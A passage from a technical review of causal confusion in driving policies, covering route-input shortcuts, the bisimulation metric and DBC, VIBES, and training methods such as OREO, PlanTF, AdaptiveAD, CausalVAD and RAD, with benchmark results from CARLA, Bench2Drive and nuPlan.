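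Nguyen and colleagues removed that layer and supplied the point earlier. This raised the driving score on Longest6 v2, a set of CARLA routes about 2 km long, from 34.1 to 40.7. Giving the planner three successive points raised it to 42.1, a gain small enough to be chance, though performance also improved on Bench2Drive. The shortcut had helped keep the cars on their routes by making them snap back to the target points, so they now left their routes more often.

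These gains show that design can strengthen or weaken a shortcut, but the same study supports the case for better data. The original expert reacted to road users that the student's sensors could not detect. A student that cannot see why the expert brakes can only link the braking to something else in view. When the researchers made the expert ignore such road users and drive more cautiously, the student's score on Longest6 v2 rose from 22.5 to 34.1 with no change to its design. On Bench2Drive, changing the expert added only 1.4 points, less than either change to the route input.

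A policy that received a whole route developed a similar dependence. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a lane-keeping model to make turns in photorealistic simulators. They then pushed the car off its line at junctions and trained the policy to return, which it learned to do partly by following the route input. When they shifted the route sideways by 1.75 metres, the planned path moved by 38% of that distance, about twice as far as a control policy's path.

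This dependence caused failures in a simulator that supplies a route metres away from the lane at corners. After the extra training, the policy drove only two of the 12 turns it had previously driven cleanly without errors. With an accurate route, it drove 11 cleanly. Randomly shifting the route during training reduced the dependence to the control's level, but with the inaccurate route the policy still drove only six of the 12 turns cleanly.

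Some of this steering towards target points is not learned. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's standard controller often replaces a planner's steering with its own steering towards the target point. On a ten-route subset, they tested a program that ignored all sensors, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the target point. It scored 48.6, close to UniAD's 53.4 and VAD's 52.4. When they stopped the controller from overriding the planners, UniAD's score fell to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at 52.5. Ten routes is a small sample, but such a large fall suggests that the controller had hidden serious steering faults in UniAD.

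Route information is still legitimate evidence, and planners can also make too little use of it. In Gao and colleagues' tests, training one planner without the route lowered its pass rate on turns by 7 to 29 percentage points, depending on the simulator, often because it went the wrong way. *PlanContext* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 planners by changing only the navigation command in recorded scenes. When the car could take the new route immediately, the best planner responded correctly and safely in only 22.5% of cases. DiffusionDrive did so in 3.3%, but it succeeded in 65.4% of cases where the car should have delayed or refused the new command. A planner that mostly ignores commands can do well on those cases without understanding the scene.

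### When context is good evidence

Taking down a school sign would not remove children from the road, so in the terms of the backdoor adjustment, the sign has no effect on whether a child is there. A careful driver still slows down for it, even where it sets no speed limit, because a child is more likely to be hidden behind a parked van where there is a school sign. The adjustment estimates what would happen if someone moved the sign, but the driver needs the probability that a child is near, given where the sign is.

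In the invented cone example, seeing cones raises the probability of roadworks from 20% to 82%, which is a good reason to slow down if a bend hides the lane ahead. Once the policy can see whether the lane is closed, the cones add no useful information, since the expert changes lane equally often with and without them. The response should also suit the uncertainty, because slowing down does little harm if the cue turns out to be wrong, whereas swerving into the oncoming lane can cause a crash.

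A cue is useful only if its link to the hazard holds where the car will drive. Children gather near schools in most towns, but the link between a particular row of parked cars and one of them pulling out exists only in CARLA. The absence of a useful cue does not always mean the road is safe. An emergency vehicle is more likely than an ordinary car to cross a junction without the right of way, so a policy should be ready to yield to it. But SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had more collisions when Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced the emergency vehicle in such a scenario with an ordinary car. Both planners appear to have driven as if the ordinary car would give way, even as it entered their path.

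Darkness and rain are also legitimate reasons to drive differently. Nguyen and colleagues made their expert slow down at night and in heavy rain because the student's cameras see less in those conditions. A simple test for spurious cues can wrongly flag such caution as a fault. Guo and colleagues found this problem with a test that flagged any object whose influence varied with the weather or time of day. Their alternative counts an object as relevant only if it could physically affect the car's path, which would wrongly exclude a school sign.

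A tester who adds a school sign to a scene and counts any slowing as an error would penalise good driving. Moving a construction site to the opposite lane was a fairer test of PlanT 2.0, because the planner's input was enough to determine that its own lane was clear.

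## The formal case for ignoring what does not affect the outcome

A tester can see that a construction site in the opposite lane is irrelevant, but nobody can judge every cloud, shadow and shop front in a camera image by hand. The bisimulation metric makes this unnecessary because it compares situations only by their present and future rewards. Zhang and colleagues used it to train a simulated car.

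### When two situations count as the same

A Markov decision process models step-by-step decisions using a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′, and a discount factor γ. The reward and the probability of each next state depend only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that still matters.

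A bisimulation relation sorts the states into groups. Two states may share a group only if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each group with the same probability. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces the idea to a 1960 work about when the states of a random process can be merged without losing the property that the present determines what comes next. Putting every state in its own group also meets the conditions, so the useful relation is the coarsest one, which merges as many states as the conditions allow.

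This relation is too strict for most purposes, because a billionth of a point of reward is enough to separate two states. The bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no answer with a distance:

d(s₁, s₂) = maxₐ [(1 − c) |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c W(P(· | s₁, a), P(· | s₂, a))].

The first part is the difference in immediate reward. The second compares the two sets of possible next states, and the weight c, between 0 and 1, determines how much the future counts. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one probability distribution into the other. Each move is counted as the amount of probability moved times the distance d between the two states, and W is the smallest possible total. Since d appears on both sides of the formula, a program can start with all distances at zero and apply the formula repeatedly until they stop changing.

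Suppose c = 0.9 and two states differ only in the shape of a cloud, which drifts the same way whatever the car does. The rewards are equal, and the next states again differ only in the cloud. Every round of the calculation therefore gives 0, so the distance between the two states is 0.

A permanently clear road earns a reward of 1 at every step, and a permanently blocked one earns 0. The distance between them must satisfy d = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × d, so d = 1, which is the largest distance possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

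Differences further in the future add less to the distance. If two roads earn the same reward now but one is certain to become permanently blocked after n steps, the distance between them is 0.9ⁿ. That is 0.35 for 10 steps and about 0.00003 for 100 steps, which is five seconds of driving at 20 steps a second. With c = 0.99 instead of 0.9, the distance for 100 steps is 0.37.

### Learning the distance from camera images

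There are too many possible camera images to apply this formula to every pair. Zhang and colleagues' method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), instead trains an encoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, so that distances between these lists approximate the metric. DBC also compares only the actions that the current policy takes instead of searching over all actions, which gives an on-policy metric.

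As the car drives, the encoder turns the latest images into a vector z of 50 numbers, and the policy uses z to choose an action. The program stores the images, the action, the reward and the next images. After each step, it draws 128 of these experiences, pairs each with another at random, and updates three networks in turn.

The first is the policy, which learns by soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One part of SAC estimates the total future reward of each action, and another shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates while keeping some randomness. Training also adjusts the encoder to reduce errors in the reward estimates.

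The second is the encoder, which training adjusts to reduce the loss

J = (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γW₂)².

Here ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors, rᵢ and rⱼ are the rewards, and W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance between the predicted next vectors. If two images show the same traffic under different skies, their rewards and predicted next vectors match, so the loss pulls their vectors together. The loss moves the vectors apart if only one image shows a blocked lane.

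The third part is a dynamics model, which predicts the next vector from the current vector and the action. It outputs a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) rather than a single prediction because W₂ between two Gaussians has a simple formula. Zhang and colleagues found that updating the parts separately was more stable than combining everything in one loss.

A common alternative trains the encoder to reconstruct the whole image from its vector. This encoder must store clouds and buildings, because errors in those pixels count as much as errors anywhere else. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated robots. A reconstruction method generally performed best against plain backgrounds, but DBC did substantially better than the reconstruction methods when ordinary videos played behind the robots.

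### How much reward a policy can lose

Merging similar states simplifies learning but may cost reward, and Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the cost. Suppose the encoder sorts states into clusters in which no two states are more than 2ε apart. Let V*(s) be the largest total discounted reward obtainable from state s, and let V*(φ(s)) be the same quantity after merging. If c is at least as large as γ, then

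|V*(s) − V*(φ(s))| ≤ 2ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − c)).

Dividing by 1 − c converts a distance into a difference in total reward. With γ = c = 0.9, the clear road is worth 10 in total and the blocked road 0. The distance between them is 1, and dividing it by 0.1 gives the difference of 10. Dividing by 1 − γ accounts for the merging error recurring at every later step.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = c = 0.9, the bound is 2. Rewards between 0 and 1 can total at most 10, so merging loses at most a fifth of the maximum. With γ = c = 0.99, the bound is 200 but the maximum total is only 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. Zhang and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in their experiments. If c is also 0.99, guaranteeing a loss of at most a tenth of the maximum requires ε = 0.0005, which is 20 times smaller.

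Learning errors loosen the guarantee further. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) derives a bound that includes the dynamics model's error. With the weights in DBC's loss and γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies that error by 19,800. Both bounds grow without limit as γ approaches 1. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes that essentially all such metrics in practical use require discounting, which excludes problems where the last minute of a drive counts as much as the first. A method with a loose bound may still work, but experiments are then the only evidence that it does.

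### The causes of reward

The metric also has a causal reading. In a causal graph, a variable is an ancestor of the reward if a chain of arrows leads from it to the reward. A collision lowers the reward, the gap to the car ahead affects whether a collision happens, and that car's speed affects the gap. The car's speed is therefore an ancestor even though the reward formula does not include it. Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance between a state and a changed copy of it is 0 if the changed variable is not an ancestor, and can be positive if it is.

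The dashboard brake light that de Haan and colleagues' model A relied on affects neither the traffic nor the reward, so two states that differ only in the light have a distance of 0. An encoder that followed the metric exactly would remove the light from the policy's input.

The guarantee holds for the full metric, which considers every action, but not for the on-policy version that DBC learns. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) shows that the on-policy version may keep irrelevant detail even when the policy is optimal. If a policy already brakes whenever the light is on, the light changes what the car does and therefore its reward, so the distance between two states that differ only in the light is no longer 0. The metric can therefore preserve a bad habit that the policy has already learned. The same can happen with an optimal policy when two actions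 are equally good overall but earn their rewards at different times. If the policy chooses between them by the shape of a cloud, the distance between states that differ only in that shape is no longer 0 either.

The method also shares a limit with the backdoor adjustment: it cannot separate cones from roadworks if the two always appear together in training.

### The highway test

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on a figure-of-eight highway in CARLA with 20 other vehicles. The policy received a wide image from five roof cameras, which together covered 300 degrees, and had 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds to drive as far as possible. Its reward at each step was

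progress in metres − 0.0001 × collision impulse − |steering|,

where the impulse is in newton-seconds and steering ranges from −1 to 1.

They compared DBC with SAC alone, which learned directly from the images, and with DeepMDP, whose encoder learned to predict the reward and its own next output. They used three random seeds and averaged the results over 100 episodes after 100,000 training steps.

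| | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful episodes | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Distance driven | 123 m | 107 m | 179 m |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |
| Average steering | 16.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Average braking | 1.3% | 4.3% | 1.6% |

DBC drove furthest and steered most smoothly, but it crashed harder than DeepMDP, which braked more than twice as much. Its lead in distance is several times the standard error. Its success rate was seven points higher than DeepMDP's, but that difference is small enough to be chance, and three seeds are too few to estimate well how much the results vary between training runs.

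These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. A car travelling at a steady 13 km/h would cover 179 metres in the 50 seconds allowed. About three-quarters of DBC's episodes failed.

The experiment also did not isolate the effect of ignoring irrelevant detail, since a better encoder can improve driving in other ways. A plot of the encodings gave some direct evidence that the encoder ignored such detail, because images with an obstacle on the right lay close together whether the obstacle was a dark wall, a bright car or a truck. *Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a more systematic test in CARLA that measures the distances between encodings of nearly the same spot under different sun, rain and shadows.

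An encoder that gives every image the same vector makes all distances zero, so small distances are not enough. Luo and colleagues therefore compare P, the average distance between encodings of the same situation with different irrelevant detail, with N, the average distance between encodings of randomly chosen situations. Their denoising factor, (N − P) / (N + P), is 1 when the encoder ignores irrelevant detail completely but still separates situations, and about 0 when irrelevant detail changes the encoding as much as a change of situation does.

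### Whether the distance itself helps

Liang, Chen and Liu (2023), in *Sequential Action-Induced Invariant Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, used the same highway task but left out DBC because its public code did not reproduce the standard performance. Their method, SAR, trains the encoder to keep the information that reflects the car's sequence of actions. SAR completed 30% of episodes and drove 219 metres. These results are not directly comparable with DBC's because they are best scores from runs of up to 400,000 steps, and the two teams may define success differently. Liang and colleagues count an episode as a success if it reaches the time limit, while Zhang and colleagues label their measure only "successes (100m)".

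Luo and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with five metric-learning methods and 370 combinations of simulated robot task and visual or sensor noise. DBC consistently performed worst. To find out what the metric contributed, they trained a separate encoder on the metric loss alone. It filtered out some noise, but less than an encoder that learned to predict its own next output. Adding the metric loss to that prediction task generally didn't improve the results further.

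A standard step that rescales the encoder's output mattered more. On one task with a four-legged robot, it raised DeepMDP's score from 381 to 891 out of 1,000, but DBC's only from 220 to 291. DeepMDP uses no bisimulation distance, so DBC's lead on the highway may not have come from that distance. However, Luo and colleagues tested robots rather than cars, and used only SAC as the underlying algorithm.

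Part of the trouble is that DBC can estimate a nonzero distance between a state and itself, as Bertran, Talbott and colleagues (2022) show in *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation*. Suppose a policy brakes half the time in some state, for a reward of 0, and drives on half the time, for a reward of 1. Two independent samples from this state have different rewards half the time, so the average estimated difference is 0.5 when it should be 0. Bertran and colleagues use the same random numbers for both samples, which removes this difference. This improved results on robot tasks with distracting backgrounds.

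Averaging the rewards before comparing them also gives a distance of 0 here, but it can hide differences between states. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two states in which a policy acts differently but earns the same average reward, so the on-policy distance is 0. The paper proposes averaging the reward differences over all pairs of actions instead. This version improved results on simulated robots, but it again gives a state with varied rewards a nonzero distance from itself. Researchers have not settled which of these errors does more harm.

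### Exploding and collapsing encodings

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong identified two ways DBC's training can break down. In one, the encodings explode. Given the weights in DBC's loss, the true distance between two states can never exceed the range of the rewards divided by 1 − γ, which is 100 for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. But the dynamics model can predict vectors further apart than this. The encoder then spreads its own vectors to match, and the next predictions spread further still.

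The opposite fault is collapse, in which the encoder gives every state the car has visited the same vector. This can reduce the loss to zero if all those states earned the same reward. A car that drives at a steady speed and has not yet crashed is close to this case, because it has so far earned as much reward with a pedestrian ahead as on an empty road.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prevent explosion by limiting the length of the vectors. To counter collapse, they reward the policy for reaching states that its dynamics model predicts badly, and they train the encoder to retain enough information to identify which action led from one state to the next. In one test, a policy balancing a pole received a reward only when the pole was within 1% of the usual range of angles. Even without distractions, DBC failed, while SAC by itself succeeded. Limiting the vectors brought DBC up to SAC's level.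 When noise was added, the version that also rewarded exploration still solved the task, but SAC failed. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong had to tune the strength of the extra terms by hand.

### What the reward leaves out

The most basic objection is that the metric defines relevance by the reward the designer chose. The highway reward has no term for traffic lights or speed limits, so an encoder trained on it could discard a red light unless running the light affected collisions or progress. Zhang and colleagues' own theorem implies that a trained encoder suits a new reward only if the causes of that reward are among the causes of the old one. In their robot tests, an encoder trained for walking also worked for standing and running, but they would not expect it to work for picking up objects.

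The choice of reward is not obvious either. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reward formulas in CARLA that weigh safety, comfort and efficiency differently, so each defines relevance differently. The best reply is that any judgement of relevance presupposes a goal, and a formula at least makes that goal explicit. Roelofs and colleagues' labellers also disagreed about which road users mattered, and they had no written rule that anyone could inspect. This reply works only if somebody can write a reward that covers good driving, and it does not help with planners trained by imitation, which receive no reward and need other methods.

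The weights in a reward function matter as much as the list of terms. Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a wall at 20 m/s and stops dead. The impulse is 30,000 newton-seconds, so the highway reward deducts 3 points, the value of three metres of progress. It deducts the same amount for turning the wheel fully for 0.15 seconds. The direct penalty for the crash is therefore small, although the car also loses the reward for the distance it could still have driven.

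The encoder may also discard features that signal rare hazards. If c is again 0.9 and passing a parked van carries a one-in-a-thousand chance that the road becomes permanently blocked at the next step, the distance between this road and an otherwise identical one without the van is 0.9 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.0009. That is well within a tolerance of 0.01, so the encoder may merge the two. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that discarding information in this way could lead to unsafe decisions in unfamiliar situations.

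The van affects the exact metric, and a designer can increase its effect by raising the penalty for the blocked road. Making that penalty 1,000 times as large raises the distance to 0.9. But a larger penalty has no effect on an encoder trained without examples of the hazard. *SAVGO* (2026) cites evidence that events missing from recorded data distort the learned distances, and recordings of competent drivers contain very few crashes.

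### Hidden state and the variational approach

DBC also assumes that a few successive images determine the full state, which is false if a child is standing behind a van or the car passed a speed-limit sign a minute ago. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) therefore compare histories, meaning everything the policy has observed and done so far. Two histories are equivalent if every action has the same reward probabilities after both and the same probability of leading to each group of equivalent later histories. By this definition, a cue such as a school sign can be relevant when the view is blocked.

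The VIBES method uses an encoder to summarise the history as a short code, and two networks to predict the next code. One network uses only the present code and the action, while the other, called the adversary, uses the whole history. If the adversary predicts better, the present code lacks information needed to predict the next one, and training adjusts the encoder to close the gap. The code must also be enough to predict the reward. The method does not calculate distances between pairs of states or reconstruct the image.

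Freed and colleagues tested VIBES on six simulated robot tasks with unfamiliar background videos, changing robot colours and a moving camera. It scored 701 on average, compared with 599 for the best earlier method and 68 for DBC. Replacing its adversary with image reconstruction lowered the average to 417 but raised the score on a walking task from 574 to 639.

Reconstruction can also succeed if the network is large enough to store the background. The reconstruction-based DreamerV3 had three times as many parameters as VIBES and did about as well on two robot-arm tasks set in front of real indoor scenes.

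VIBES still does not fully separate the task from the background. On one robot-arm task, Freed and colleagues found each image's five nearest neighbours among the encodings and measured how often those neighbours showed the same indoor scene as the image. The rate was 8.0% for VIBES and 40.9% for DreamerV3, compared with about 1.1% expected by chance.

The theory does not close this gap, because an encoder that keeps the entire history also satisfies the objective. VIBES discards information only because its code, a fixed-length vector with a little random noise added, has limited capacity. The proof that the best possible encoder yields a bisimulation relation requires training data that cover all histories and actions, as well as perfect predictions, which an encoder with this noise cannot achieve. Like DBC, VIBES learns what matters for one reward, so a new reward requires a new encoder.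 Freed and colleagues tested it only in simulation, and not on driving.

In a task where a robot arm had to reach a randomly placed goal, VIBES scored 930, while the best earlier method scored 598 and SAR scored 108. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods mainly keep information about what the robot's actions influence, and so discard information about the goal. A driving policy with such an encoder could represent its own motion in detail but omit the traffic light, which its actions do not affect.

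## Training methods that reduce reliance on irrelevant features

Imitation learning has no reward to define which features are relevant, so designers have to supply that knowledge another way. They can hide a suspect input during training, process it separately, subtract its estimated influence, or change the target the policy learns to match. Each method relies on an assumption about which features are irrelevant, and helps only to the extent that the assumption is true.

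### Hiding past motion and ego status

One of the oldest remedies is to withhold the misleading input in some training examples. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale trained a planner on about 60 days of recorded driving. Its input was a top-down drawing of the road, the traffic and the car's own past positions. In half of the training examples, they erased the past positions and kept only the current one, to prevent the planner from learning to stop at a stop sign only when its recent path showed that it was already slowing down. A planner that learned this would never stop at the sign when it was driving the car itself.

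The finished planner responded to the right causes in a simple test. It behaved correctly in all 20 simulated scenarios run with and without a stop sign, and in all 20 run with and without other vehicles. But hiding past positions was not enough to produce good driving. A version with only this change hit a parked car in about half of its trials and never recovered after starting off-centre on a bend. The finished planner had also learned from artificially disturbed paths and from penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. Every version tested used the hiding, so the experiments do not show how much it contributed.

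In *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Cheng, Chen and colleagues isolated the effect with PlanTF, a planner that receives object positions instead of images. They used nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The closed-loop scores below are out of 100 and come from 15-second simulations in which other traffic repeats its recorded movements.

| What the planner knows about its own car | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
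|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90.3 | 61.0 |
| Current position and heading only | 81.1 | 86.0 |
| The same, plus speed, acceleration and steering angle | 88.6 | 83.2 |
| All of these, with random hiding in training | 87.1 | 86.5 |

The planner got its best open-loop score, and by far its worst closed-loop score, when it received the car's past motion. Without past motion, it still took shortcuts from the car's current state. When the researchers changed only the steering reading, from 0.15 to 0.5 radians, the planned path left the road. They then hid speed, acceleration and steering angle at random during training, so the planner had to learn to plan with or without them. It always received position and heading, and it received all five readings when it drove.

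Random hiding raised the closed-loop score by 3.3 points, or by 5.8 points when other traffic reacted to the car. The gain over a planner given only position and heading was much smaller. On a harder set of scenes with reacting traffic, that planner scored slightly higher (63.1 against 61.7).

PLUTO, a later planner, also learns to respond to relevant changes. As *CarPLAN* (2026) describes it, the training program makes altered copies of a scene, for example by removing the car ahead or inverting the traffic light. Training then pushes the planner's internal representations of the original and the altered copy apart, because the right action may have changed. However, PLUTO's driving scores depend on both the network and a rule-based module, which, according to *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025), simulates the candidate paths and helps select the final one.

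### Masking objects and image patches

Speed is easy to hide because it has its own input. In a camera image, nobody knows in advance which object will mislead the policy, and hiding scattered pixels achieves little because neighbouring pixels show the same object. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduces OREO, a method that hides whole objects. OREO first trains a network to compress each image into a grid of cells and replace each cell with the nearest of 512 learned codes. Parts of the image that look alike, such as the digits of a game score, tend to share a code. While the policy learns, OREO drops each code with a probability of one half and blanks every cell that has it. This prevents the policy from depending on any single kind of object. When the policy acts, it receives the complete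 image.

The researchers tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, as in de Haan and colleagues' experiments. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, OREO raised the average score from 73.2% to 105.6%, while masking random square blocks raised it to 91.7%. In CARLA, policies trained with OREO on 150 demonstrations completed 30% of routes with traffic, compared with 18% for plain imitation and 26% for ordinary dropout, which hides individual features at random. The CARLA results come from four training runs with a spread of about five points, so OREO's advantage over dropout could be due to chance.

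In *See Less, Drive Better*, Mallak, Aasi and colleagues (2026) hide parts of the image without identifying any objects. Their policy receives features from BLIP-2, a pretrained image and language model that they leave unchanged. BLIP-2 divides each camera image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. These lists share much of the same information because the model mixes information across the whole image. The researchers suspected that this duplication helps a policy memorise spurious correlations, so their method, Stochastic Patch Selection, keeps only a random half of the patches in every frame, both in training and when driving.

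The policy was trained on simulated country roads on dry summer days and tested in 14 other conditions, including snow, night and city streets. Its score was the share of a 20-second drive that passed before the car left its lane, came too close to something or turned too far from the lane's direction. It averaged 90.4%, compared with 84.2% for the same design with all patches. The largest gain, from 62% to 82%, came on dry city streets by day. The policy also drove a real car through a park and an underground garage without further training.

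The researchers tried nine versions that varied the share of patches dropped and the way they were dropped. One scored 79.5%, below the baseline, and the nine averaged 87.7%. The 90.4% figure comes from the version that did best in the test conditions, so it probably overstates the gain to expect in new conditions.

### Separating the scene from the car's own state

Random hiding does not change the planner's internal connections, which Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* are the root of the problem. Planners such as VAD mix ego status into their internal map of the surroundings early on, so the planning stage can take the car's speed from the map and make little use of the rest of it.

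The AdaptiveAD planner has two branches. One builds a map from the cameras, without ego status, and plans from the lanes and road users in that map. The other includes ego status and plans directly from its own map. A final network combines the two plans, with weights that depend on the scene. The method assumes that the designer knows which input the planner is likely to use as a shortcut.

Separation blurred moving objects, because the first branch could no longer use the car's own movement to line up successive images. On nuScenes, splitting the planner raised the displacement error from 0.57 to 0.62 m, although it lowered the collision rate from 0.22% to 0.15%. To reduce the blur, Tang and colleagues trained the first branch's map to resemble the second's, which may also have reintroduced some information about speed. This change and two further additions, rather than the separation itself,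 brought the error down to 0.47 m, compared with 0.61 m for VAD.

A false speed reading of zero raised AdaptiveAD's error to 4.08 m and VAD's to 5.54 m. Both errors were about nine times the planner's normal error, so the two planners' relative dependence on speed was nearly the same. With an unrealistic reading of 100 m/s, AdaptiveAD did much better, with an error of 5.06 m compared with VAD's 14.93 m. But the test cannot distinguish a shortcut from legitimate use of speed. In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, AdaptiveAD succeeded on 19.2% of the 220 routes and VAD on 16.9%, a difference of about five routes.

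### Subtracting the context

A context such as "busy junction" affects the representation of every object in the scene, so a designer can't remove its influence by hiding or rerouting a single input. If the cars ahead usually brake at junctions, a planner may learn to slow down at empty junctions and react late to a car that brakes elsewhere. *CausalVAD* tries to remove such influences with an approximate backdoor adjustment.

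The method first needs a stand-in for the unlabelled contexts. A trained VAD processes all the recordings, and a clustering program groups the resulting object queries by similarity. The centre of each group, called a prototype, represents a typical context. The dictionary holds ten prototypes for objects, three for map elements and six for the movements of other road users. The researchers then freeze the dictionary and train a new planner from scratch, which corrects each query before the next stage uses it:

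q′ = q − g ⊙ c(q).

Here q is the original query, c(q) is the part of it that the network can rebuild from the prototypes, and g is a learned gate between 0 and 1 that sets how much to subtract. For example, the network subtracts from each road user's query some of what it can rebuild from the map prototypes. A similar correction to the detector's class scores should keep it from classifying an unclear shape as a pedestrian just because a pushchair is nearby.

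The subtraction is valid only if causal and spurious parts add up. In symbols, the assumption is

φ(S, z) ≈ φ_causal(S) + λφ_spurious(z),

where φ is the feature that the network computes for scene S in context z, and λ is the strength of the context's influence. This fails when the context changes what a feature means. Rain lengthens the stopping distance, so the right response to a 20-metre gap depends on the weather, and no fixed "rain" part can be taken away to leave the correct answer. The supplement to *CausalVAD* describes the method as a practical approximation and not a proof that it identifies causes.

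Clustering finds common contexts, but a common context, such as a school sign, can be good evidence for how to drive. The gate should preserve the useful part, but it learns from the same loss as VAD, and that loss favours any feature that predicts the expert's path. If a spurious feature predicts that path throughout the recordings, the loss does not reward opening the gate. The researchers froze the dictionary because training could otherwise cancel the correction by shrinking the prototypes to zero, but closing the gate would also cancel it.

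In open-loop tests on nuScenes, the method lowered the displacement error of VAD-Tiny, a small version of VAD, from 0.74 to 0.54 m and its collision rate from 0.44% to 0.11%. The test closest to the method's purpose, also open-loop, added strong noise to the map queries. This raised VAD-Tiny's error to 2.35 m but CausalVAD's to only 0.86 m. A speed reading of zero still multiplied both models' errors by about nine.

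The closed-loop gain was smaller. Without any training in CARLA, CausalVAD completed 19.4% of Bench2Drive's routes, compared with 14.2% for VAD-Tiny. CausalVAD has 4.7 million more parameters than VAD-Tiny. The researchers varied the number of prototypes and the clustering program but did not try a dictionary of random vectors, so the extra capacity may explain part of the improvement.

### Changing the training signal

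Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, trace causal confusion to the expert driver's path. Drivers drift within their lane for reasons that cameras don't record, such as habit or an unsteady hand. A planner that must reproduce every drift can therefore only link it to something in view that didn't cause it.

They therefore took a planner similar to VAD and changed its targets, using the lanes and road users that the planner itself detects:

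- Where the expert's path runs close to the centre line of the chosen lane, the centre line replaces it as the target.
- The planner must choose between its current lane and the lanes on either side, and the end of the expert's path determines the correct choice.
- The planner incurs a penalty if its path overlaps the predicted position of another road user.

On Bench2Drive, the success rate was 48.6%, compared with 15.0% for VAD. Open-loop tests would have barely shown this improvement, since the displacement error fell only from 0.91 to 0.77 m. As the researchers added the changes one at a time, the success rate on merging and overtaking rose from 14.9% with imitation alone to 25.4% with centre lines, 34.1% with lane choice and 54.2% with the collision penalty. A version that never learned to match the expert's path directly still reached 33.4%, despite a displacement error of 2.89 m.

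These large closed-loop gains are only indirect evidence that the policy relies less on irrelevant features. Huang and colleagues did not change irrelevant parts of a scene to see whether the plan stayed the same, and a collision penalty can improve driving without removing any shortcut. The comfort score also fell from 46.0 to 12.4. The method depends on accurate perception, because a wrongly detected lane becomes a wrong target. Replacing the expert's path with the centre line can also erase small deviations made for good reason, such as giving a cyclist more room.

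A newer method, *CausalDrive* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026), splits the training target in two. It uses the route, the map and the car's current state to compute the path the car would take with no other road users. One network learns this path, and a second learns how the expert departed from it. Nearby cars therefore cannot directly influence the path the first network predicts. The second network still learns by imitation, so it can link a reaction to the wrong object. The planner scored 91.2 out of 100 on NAVSIM, which is not a closed-loop test. Part of the system had learned to predict that same score to choose between candidate paths.

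Reinforcement learning changes the training signal more thoroughly, because a policy loses reward whenever a shortcut causes a crash. For example, a policy that follows its own brake light loses reward each time it hits a pedestrian. In *RAD* (2025), researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Horizon Robotics trained a policy by trial and error in photorealistic reconstructions of real places. They added rewards for handling dangerous events and kept an imitation term so that the car would drive more like a person. In reconstructions the policy had not seen, its collision rate was a third that of policies trained by imitation.

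The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from removing shortcuts, because a policy also learns through practice to recover from its own errors. Reward also does not remove every shortcut. Driving 10% slower past harmless objects reduces progress only slightly and causes no crash, so the habit may persist. The imitation term can even strengthen it if the expert also slowed down near those objects.

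### How the methods compare

The table gives only closed-loop results. Each row has its own baseline, and most use different tests, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable across rows.

| Method | What changes | What it assumes | Closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Training hides speed, acceleration and steering at random | The designer knows the suspect inputs | nuPlan score: 83.2 to 86.5 |
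| OREO | Training hides all image regions that share a code | No single kind of object should decide the action | CARLA success with traffic: 18% to 30% |
| Stochastic Patch Selection | The policy sees a random half of the image patches | The remaining patches hold enough information | Share of drive before a failure: 84.2% to 90.4% |
| AdaptiveAD | Scene and ego status have separate branches | Early access to ego status causes the shortcut | Bench2Drive success: 16.9% to 19.2% |
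| CausalVAD | The planner subtracts typical contexts | Causal and spurious parts add up | Bench2Drive success: 14.2% to 19.4% |
| Perception-guided self-supervision | Lanes and predicted movements supply targets | Small departures from the lane centre are noise | Bench2Drive success: 15.0% to 48.6% |
| RAD | The policy learns from the results of its actions | Harmful shortcuts lower the reward | Collision rate: a third of that of imitation |

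### When masking hides the real cause

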